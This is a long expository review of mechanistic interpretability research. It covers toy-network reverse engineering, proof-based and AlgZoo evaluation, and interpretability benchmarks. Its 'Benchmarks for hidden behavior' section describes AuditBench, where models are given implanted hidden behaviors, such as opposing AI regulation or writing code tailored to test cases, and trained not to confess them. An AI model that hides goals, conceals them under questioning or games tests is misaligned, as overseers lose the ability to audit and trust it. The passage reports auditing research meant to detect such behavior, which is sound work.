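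The network first represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a frequency. These are the coordinates of a clock hand that makes k/113 of a full turn for every unit of a. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

It then combines the waves for a and b in its attention and MLP layers (an MLP layer is a layer of neurons that works on each token separately). The combination follows two trigonometric identities:

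cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the clock, this rotates the hand for a forward by the angle for b. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because a hand that passes the top of the clock keeps going around.

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score for each frequency:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

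The correct answer scores 1, since a + b − c is then 0 or 113. The network adds the scores for its five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For example, if a = 100 and b = 50, the correct answer is 37. If the frequencies have equal weight, 37 gets a total of 5. A single frequency would barely distinguish 37 from some wrong answers. At frequency 14, the answer 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost one full turn. But 45 does worse at the other frequencies, so its total is only 1.4. The total for 38 is −2.0.

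Nanda and colleagues supported this account with evidence from the network's weights and activations. The input weights contained substantial amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later layers made significant use of five of those. The weights from the neurons to the outputs consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula involving a single frequency explained over 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activations.

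The strongest evidence came from interventions, because a network can contain a pattern without using it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the network's loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent, so the rest was apparently noise. Removing the ten output directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

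Knowing the algorithm also helped them explain grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to solve new ones. This network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs and needed around 10,000 passes through them before it generalized. The researchers measured how well it would do using only the five frequencies, and how much it depended on them. The wave algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the test scores barely changed. The scores improved suddenly when weight decay, a pressure toward smaller weights, removed the memorized answers. The researchers could not predict when this would happen, and their analysis took a lot of manual work on one simple task.

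*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), one of many follow-ups, extends this work from modular addition to other mathematical groups. Another follow-up, summarized by the physics and AI institute IAIFI, found that some networks trained on modular addition use this "Clock" algorithm, while others use a less intuitive one called "Pizza" or something more complex. So even a complete explanation of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task.

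### Belief states

One reverse-engineering project Open Philanthropy suggested began with a representation that researchers had found but could not yet explain. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each move. To predict the tokens as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state, a set of probabilities called a belief state.

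In one such process, the pattern is 0, then 1, then a random digit, repeated forever. An observer who doesn't know the current position gives each of the three a 1/3 probability of coming next. Suppose the next token is 1. The random digit is 1 only half the time, so the token is twice as likely to be the fixed 1. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must be the random digit, so the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

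If a 0 follows the first 1 instead, the observer considers 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. That was also true at the start, but the observer has now ruled out one of the three positions, so the two belief states lead to different predictions about later tokens. A network trained only to predict the next token might seem to have no reason to distinguish them.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues calculated the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fitting procedure alone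 had not created the fractal.

A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers to recover these states. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with only 0.31 for next-token predictions. This is good evidence that the network represents more than its next prediction, but a linear map is a kind of probe and does not show how the network calculates the belief states.

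Open Philanthropy therefore asked for research on the mechanism. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), dated the day before the call opened, had already explained much of it. An observer calculates each new belief from the previous one, whereas attention processes the earlier tokens in parallel. The paper examines how a transformer can update beliefs despite this difference.

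They found that attention uses an approximation. It starts from the default belief π, which an observer would hold before reading any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token so far:

approximate belief = π + sum over tokens of (belief given only that token − π)

The corrections shrink with distance. For one process, each step back multiplied a token's influence by about 0.55. The formula doesn't account for how tokens combine, so it produces a different fractal from the correct one. The researchers found exactly the formula's fractal in the activations after the attention layer. The MLP layer then turns it into something close to the correct belief states. Their theory also predicted the attention pattern and the directions that attention adds to the residual stream, so it explains much more than a probe does.

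Other researchers worked on networks that behave like finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built a program that converts small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into finite-state machines and then into Python code. It solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) describes a similar method that converts small transformers into short programs in RASP, a language designed to match their structure. The method works only for simple tasks and for transformers that can also handle longer inputs than those in their training data.

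### The length of a proof

How much of a network an explanation covers is partly a matter of judgment. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this more objectively, by whether the explanation leads to a short proof that the network performs well.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the one just below it, then copy the numbers they attend to, so they usually output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

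Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can prove this figure by running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. An explanation makes shortcuts possible. For instance, the order of the four numbers hardly affects the result, so a proof can cover several orders at once. But it has to assume the worst about everything it skips. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy falls. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

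| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the network's main paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up components | 2 million | 34.9% |

Separating the paths reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, which is strong evidence that this part of the explanation is right. The next step reduces the computation by a factor of only 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. Strategies that used more understanding tended to have shorter proofs, and among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

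The main obstacle is noise. If ten parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 with random signs, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1. In a deep network, such worst-case totals can quickly make the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspected that there is often no short explanation for why random errors cancel. If so, a network could be well understood in the ordinary sense and still have no useful short proof.

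Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test the link between understanding and proof length on newly reverse-engineered networks, because the evidence came from one kind of task and from networks without MLP layers. The proofs had also given no substantially new insight into the networks. If the link holds for very different mechanisms, researchers could compare explanations without relying on their own sense of clarity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for such comparisons because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, and cites two later papers that use the method.

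### AlgZoo

One way around the noise problem is to estimate the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggested this, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, has made it central to its work. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task.

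ARC judges an explanation by how accurately it lets researchers estimate the network's performance, which they must deduce from the weights without running examples. Their estimate is compared with one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Random sampling is hard to match. If a network is right about 95 percent of the time, 1,000 random inputs are enough to estimate its accuracy with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points.

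ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

The smallest network takes two inputs, and its behavior divides into six regions, each with a simple linear formula for the output. The formula always gives the correct answer in four regions, but in the other two it depends on a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only when the two inputs are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

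ARC also uses a stricter test to decide whether it fully understands a network. It counts the bits of coincidence that an explanation relies on. For example, a weight having the right sign counts as one bit, since a random weight would have that sign half the time. ARC then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the amount of selection that training could have applied. For the smallest network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considered plausible.

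The same approach fails for the network with 432 parameters, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. ARC looked for features instead and worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 neurons do. Some of them track the largest number so far, or the largest with one particular number left out. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this idea to design its own 22-neuron network, which is 99 percent accurate. ARC still could not explain the trained network, in which most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections.

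Readers of the announcement made some progress. One comment, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, describes four neurons in terms of the largest number, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader found that the network encodes positions along a spiral. Someone replied to ask whether that account could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The second reader got closer but did not produce the estimate in that discussion.

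*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that deduction can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights, but trained networks have proved harder. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described matching sampling on tiny trained networks as surprisingly difficult. ARC regards understanding the networks in AlgZoo as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks.

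### Whether the lessons transfer

An obvious objection to all this work is that language models may not solve problems the way toy networks do. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this for modular addition by asking Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to rotate around that circle, as the network of Nanda and colleagues does.

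To find the month six months after August, the model uses ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. To confirm this, the researchers copied the relevant activations from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model typically answered "February". When they copied activations from questions about months into addition problems, the model never answered with a month, and in over 60 percent of cases it output the predicted sum or that sum plus 100.

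The toy network was still a useful guide to the parts of this mechanism. Llama also uses waves to add numbers, and 28 neurons in one layer fall into groups that each handle a different wave. But the waves repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. A researcher who relied on the toy network would have known to look for waves but would have been wrong about the algorithm. That mistake could matter in practice, because when Llama gave a wrong answer about months, it had often computed the right sum and failed only at converting it, a step the toy network lacks.

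Open Philanthropy accepted that researchers might overfit to the modular addition network and its close relatives, so it chose to fund a wider range of solved networks. New candidates are easy to find in AlgZoo and in Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which sets a new small network as a public challenge in most months. Researchers can also build networks around a known algorithm to test their methods. A wider range should reveal which techniques work only on networks with regular, wave-like internal structure.

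It is a weaker answer to the problem Feucht and colleagues found. Llama probably uses ordinary addition for months because it had to learn addition anyway and could reuse it. The toy network learned only one task, so it had nothing to reuse, and neither would a hundred other networks that each learned a single task. Toy networks trained on several related tasks might show when a network reuses a method across tasks. Otherwise, researchers have to check each toy-model finding on a language model, which Open Philanthropy preferred but did not require.

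## Interpretability benchmarks

ARC grades its explanations of the AlgZoo networks by a fixed rule, but most interpretability researchers have no such rule. Open Philanthropy thought that progress had suffered because researchers disagree about how to measure it and what counts as evidence for a claim about a model's internals. Similar debates about the abilities of AI systems had led to good benchmarks, which made progress measurable and gave researchers clear targets. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would do the same for interpretability.

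Open Philanthropy set no eligibility criteria for this area. It stated only two preferences, both about benchmarks that plant a known algorithm in a network. Applicants proposing other kinds of benchmark did not have to show, for instance, that better methods would score higher.

### Circuits whose scores depend on the test

A circuit is the part of a network thought to perform one task. It usually consists of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by overwriting those activations to remove information about the input. They then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

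The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to", the model predicts "Anna". Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task by hand and found that it recovered 87 percent of the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one. A score of 100 percent would match the full model's margin, and a negative score means that the circuit assigns a higher probability to the wrong name.

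In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small, reasonable changes. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole attention heads, and the median score was well above 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average over many. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero.

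A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 in one sentence and 1 in another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the preferences first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order would have given them a substantially higher score.

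Researchers use scores from ablation tests to decide which components belong in a circuit, so a different test could lead them to a different circuit. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that define an ablation test and found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six the same way.

Even when a model's algorithm is known, which connections count as part of its circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that the tool Tracr had compiled from a short program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection's activations to zero destroys this information, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing them with activations from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. An earlier evaluation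 had graded three search methods against the circuit implied by zeroing, although the methods themselves replaced activations with those from another input. All three appeared to fail, but they scored perfectly when graded against the circuit implied by their own type of ablation.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Using the same ablation for everyone can make benchmark scores comparable, but someone still has to decide which version of the task is worth explaining.

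### Turning a goal into a test

For the first kind of benchmark that Open Philanthropy requested, researchers argue that interpretability should aim for some intermediate goal, then turn that goal into a test. Open Philanthropy cited work by Li and colleagues as an example of a goal taken from a practical application of interpretability, and gave three examples of theoretical or conceptual goals.

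*RAVEL* (Huang et al., 2024) tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. The method has to find the part of a model's activations that represents one fact, such as a city's country. Researchers then copy that part from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone, so copying all the activations would do well on the first measure but badly on the second.

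Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A version of distributed alignment search (DAS) performed best. DAS learns which directions in the activations to swap by training on examples of the effect that the swap should have.

*CausalGym* (2024), by Arora and colleagues, applies a similar idea to grammar by measuring how strongly a method's interventions affect a model's linguistic behavior. DAS again performed very well. A flexible method can succeed partly by fitting arbitrary patterns, so the benchmark includes control tasks, which serve the same purpose as random labels in tests of probes.

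The third example, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), covers only sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Developers had mostly judged new SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. An SAE with unlimited features could do this perfectly by giving every activation vector its own feature, which would explain nothing. SAEBench therefore has eight measures, including how well one feature detects a concept and whether a language model can predict from a feature's description when it will be active. Another measures absorption, in which a general feature has arbitrary gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S might miss a few such words because more specific features activate instead.

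Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality, were slightly worse than some others at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but generally made absorption worse. The researchers chose not to combine the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

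### An audit of SAEBench

Open Philanthropy asked applicants in its feature-finding area to use SAEBench where suitable. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, tested the reliability of six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He scored the same sparse autoencoder (SAE) repeatedly, tracked how scores changed during training, and trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features.

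Two measures derived from SHIFT, the technique for deleting unwanted concepts from a classifier, failed badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features removes a bias. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of the artificial data, and at the standard setting it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 500 features, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The other measure, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with SAE quality at its standard setting, and at larger settings its scores fell as SAEs trained.

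The most reliable measure was a version of the 113-task probing test that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to question the value of SAEs, but even this was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs and 0.08 for four variants of the same type, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished those variants, and four of the seven measured reconstruction, the standard that SAEBench was meant to improve on.

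The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs but doesn't overturn it. They came first on five measures, including the two that failed the audit, but also RAVEL and concept detection, which did better. Chanin's comparisons of real SAEs used only one language model. The audit is a larger problem for developers who report small gains from small changes to an SAE, because those gains could easily be noise.

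### Planting a known algorithm

In the second kind of benchmark, researchers build a network that performs an algorithm they already know and test whether interpretability methods can recover it. They therefore don't have to reverse-engineer a toy network before using it as a test. Tracr can compile such networks, but most of their weights are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on ordinary networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 small transformers that were trained rather than compiled to follow chosen algorithms. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for names.

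Suppose the algorithm adds two numbers and multiplies the sum by a third number. For the input (2, 3, 4), the sum is 5 and the answer is 20. For (1, 1, 7), the sum is 2. Replacing the 5 in the first calculation with this 2 would change the answer to 2 × 4 = 8.

The researchers assign the sum to one component of the network, such as an attention head. They run the network on both inputs, copy that head's activations from the second run into the first, and penalize the network if it does not answer 8. This teaches the head to carry the sum. They then do the same with a component that has no assigned role, and penalize the network if its answer is no longer 20. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nobody intervenes. The total loss is

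L = L(assigned components) + w · L(unassigned components) + L(ordinary answers)

where w sets the weight of the second penalty. Training continues until the network passes every check of both kinds on a separate set of inputs.

Gupta and colleagues added the second penalty to an existing technique. Without it, unassigned components still affected the networks' answers, so the supposed circuit would have been incorrect as the benchmark's ground truth.

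To score a circuit-finding method, the researchers have it rate the importance of every connection in the network. They then calculate the AUROC, which in this case is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit gets a higher rating than a random one from outside it.

InterpBench compared five methods on 16 of its networks. ACDC, which ablates connections one after another and keeps those that matter, performed best. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, did poorly. EAP-IG, a refined version that averages gradients over several steps, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can remove. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between those two methods.

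Part of this ranking may be due to how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained each network until it passed every check. That would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they might not have on ordinary models. It also undermines the researchers' argument that methods that fail on these simple networks will also fail on large ones.

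InterpBench tests only whether a method can locate a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends it to test whether AI agents can explain what each component does, by comparing their explanations with the original programs.

### Realism and a known answer

Open Philanthropy criticized InterpBench for giving each step of the algorithm its own component. This favors methods that look for whole attention heads, because they already assume this layout. The benchmark doesn't reward a method for separating two computations within one head, although superposition suggests that this ability is important in real models.

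Open Philanthropy therefore wanted, first, realistic internal structure. It wanted researchers to constrain the network as little as possible while planting the algorithm and let training determine much of the structure. Second, it wanted realistic algorithms. Nobody knows exactly which algorithms language models use, but it suggested training one network to perform many algorithms at once, as a language model must. Gupta and colleagues had proposed much the same improvements, including assigning steps of an algorithm to directions within a component. They had not tested SAEs on InterpBench because its networks have too few features.

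The more freedom a network has in training, the less certain researchers can be about which algorithm it uses. If they train it only to give correct outputs, it may learn an algorithm they did not intend, as happened with the networks that learned "Clock" or "Pizza" for modular addition. If they fix the role of every component, they know the algorithm but have built in the layout that the interpretability method is supposed to discover. As a compromise, they could require some direction in a layer to carry the sum, without choosing which direction. They would then have to check that the network does not also calculate the sum elsewhere.

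Even InterpBench's strict training leaves some doubt about which components make up a network's true circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the components in the planted circuits mattered, but when they set activations to zero, other components mattered too. They noted that the planted circuits might not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Miller and colleagues found the same ambiguity in compiled networks.

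Chanin's artificial activations avoid the problem because they don't come from a network. Researchers know every feature in them, and the features are realistic in some ways, since they overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. But each activation vector is constructed as a sum of a few directions, so the data favor methods that assume linear features, much as InterpBench favors methods that assume separate components.

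### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), released two months after the call opened, is a benchmark that compares different families of methods on the same tasks. The tasks include the names task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It fixes the alternative input used to ablate each example, to reduce the instability that Miller and colleagues described. It also keeps a private test set.

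One track is for finding circuits. The score for a single circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures the preference for the right answer, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, so that a method can't do well by choosing a convenient size. Their main measure is the area between f and 1 across those sizes. Zero is best, and a circuit that exceeds the full model's performance loses points just as one that falls short does. A second measure gives credit for higher performance, for researchers who only want the components that help.

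The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the AUROC on a network with a planted circuit, where higher is better. The other columns give the area measure for ordinary models, where lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Ablating each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
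| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

EAP-IG with varying inputs did best on average, but the best method varied by task. Plain EAP, which did poorly on InterpBench, slightly outperformed EAP-IG with varying inputs on the planted circuit and did best on the hard science questions. Ablating each connection separately measures its effect exactly, yet this method did worse than random ratings on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow, and noted that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

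The other track tests whether methods can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Researchers swap the supposed variable between two inputs and check whether the model's answer changes as a simple causal model predicts. The following percentages are averages across layers.

| Unit swapped | Position of correct option, Gemma 2 | City's continent, Gemma 2 | Carried 1 in addition, Llama 3.1 |
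|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected single activations | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation vector | 44 | 48 | 35 |

The continent task comes from RAVEL. SAE features generally did no better than the single activations that they are supposed to improve on.

Methods can score poorly on this kind of test because the model lacks the variable they are supposed to find. This may explain the addition results, where every method did poorly. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models may have no variable for carrying a 1, or may represent it nonlinearly. Feucht and colleagues later found that the same Llama model adds numbers using waves, which makes the first explanation more plausible. If it is right, the low scores on addition don't show how well the methods work.

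### Benchmarks for hidden behavior

In *AuditBench*, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 looks for behaviors implanted in a model. It can chat with the model and use one additional tool. It gets ten guesses at the hidden behavior and succeeds if any is right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool uses another model to write many varied openings for documents, which the model under investigation continues as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The next two tools, at 53.2 and 51.6 percent, also used a helper model to generate inputs. Steering the model toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent, because the steered model often claimed to have faults it did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

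The results for white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. They implanted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used a milder or a stronger method to train the models not to confess it. On the easiest combination, documents and milder training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest combination, nine of the 12 tools, white-box or not, lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. The researchers had tuned the tools only on models with the milder training, which may explain some of the difference.

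SAEs helped the agent investigate one of the models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation. It succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded 14 times with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools. In another case, SAE features referred directly to programming problems and their test cases, but the agent never worked out that the model was writing code tailored to the tests. *AuditBench* calls this difference between useful evidence and successful investigation a "tool-to-agent gap". A stronger agent might narrow this gap and change how the tools rank.

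*Pando* (2026) tests methods on models that make decisions about cars, movies and policies without explaining them. The best method, a gradient-based one called RelP, was 77.0 to 81.4 percent accurate on new cases, depending on the topic. An agent that saw only samples of the model's behavior scored 73.6 to 76.8 percent. Most other white-box methods, including one based on SAEs, scored close to that agent. The advantage of gradients was consistent across topics but small compared with the margins of error, which were about 4 points for each result.

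### Whether the rankings agree

Some broad patterns hold across the benchmarks. Gradient-based methods do well at finding which parts of a model or its input matter, in MIB's circuit track and in *Pando*. DAS leads on RAVEL and in most of MIB's tests of variables, and did very well on CausalGym. SAEs rarely lead in comparisons with other kinds of method, and AxBench found the same for steering.

DAS succeeds partly because of how these benchmarks work. It trains its directions to produce the same swap effects that the tests then measure on new examples. Geiger, who led the development of DAS, also worked on both RAVEL and MIB. Mueller and colleagues treat the DAS score as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without such training. Investigators cannot use DAS to find a variable they do not already suspect.

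Finer rankings are much less stable. The order of circuit-finding methods changes between InterpBench and MIB, and between tasks within MIB, while the order of similar SAEs depends on the measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes the field as still lacking widely accepted standards. It also treats whether a model's mechanism has an objectively correct explanation as an open question.

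Some apparent disagreements between benchmarks arise because they measure different things. In SAEBench, single SAE features detected concepts much better than single activations did, but in MIB, SAE features did no better than activations. SAEBench limits a probe to one or a few features, while MIB lets a method select as many as it needs. SAEs may therefore gather a concept into fewer units, which makes it easier for a person to inspect but not easier to change precisely.

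## More transparent architectures and externalized reasoning

Most interpretability research studies models that weren't designed to be easy to interpret. In two areas of its request, Open Philanthropy instead asked for models whose internal computation is easier to follow or that do more of their reasoning in readable text.

### Conditions for a new architecture

A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Open Philanthropy saw a trade-off between designs close to today's leading models, which are more likely to yield lessons that apply to those models, and more radical designs, which could be much easier to interpret. It would consider proposals anywhere along this range, since a simple, transparent model could be a useful stand-in for a more capable one even if it never became competitive.

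Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small open model with about 70 million parameters. They could start with toy models, but those alone would not show whether the design helps with language. They also had to say how much computing power they would need to test whether the idea works at all, and how much to test whether it can compete with existing approaches.

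The third condition was evidence that the new model is more interpretable than existing ones. After a small change to the architecture, researchers could apply the same established technique to the new model and a conventional one, then compare the results. That technique might not apply to a radical design, in which case they could look for behaviors that are easier to explain in the new model or, better still, measure success at a practical use of interpretability. An analysis of how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities was welcome but not required.

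One suggested project would replace the first half of a language model with plain-language questions. Researchers would train an SAE in a middle layer and generate a description of each feature. A second model would read the prompt and answer a question about each feature, such as whether the text mentions medicine. The answers would feed into the original model's remaining layers. With 10,000 features, this could take 10,000 answers for every token. Open Philanthropy thought such models were probably too expensive to train as described, and wanted only versions that solved this problem.

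It also warned that converting part of a model into natural language is not significant progress on its own, because people can describe a matrix multiplication in natural language too. "Multiply the first activation by 0.42, add the second times −1.3, and continue for 4,096 terms" accurately describes what a neuron computes, but a reader can't learn from it what the neuron is for. A model made of sentences would still have to pass the interpretability test.

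The area's high bar reflects doubts about whether such work is tractable and whether the funder could judge it. A 2022 attempt by Elhage and colleagues to reduce superposition illustrates these doubts. They used a new activation function, the softmax linear unit. More neurons then responded to a single recognizable concept, and the models predicted text about as well as before. But lower average activity can hide a neuron's other meanings instead of removing them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, as Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer*. The guide also cited a later attempt by Tamkin and colleagues to eliminate superposition.

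### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed nearly all of these connections. They hoped that a neuron with few connections would have to represent concepts more simply.

After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. For example, if two weights are kept, 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.2 become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training started with a dense network, in which any weight could be nonzero, and the number of weights kept usually fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers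 also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

The models learned to predict Python code. To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. To find it, they gave every neuron and channel a switch and trained the switches to keep errors low while leaving as few parts on as possible. A part that was off kept its average activation regardless of the input. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which a circuit would reach by giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent every time. They measured a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its parts.

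At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Some of this difference may come from how connections are counted. The search for circuits removes neurons and channels but not individual connections, so ten neurons that read from the same ten channels add 100 connections to a dense circuit, even if most of those connections barely matter. In a sparse model, most of them would be zero and so not counted.

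A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues also interpreted three simple-looking circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

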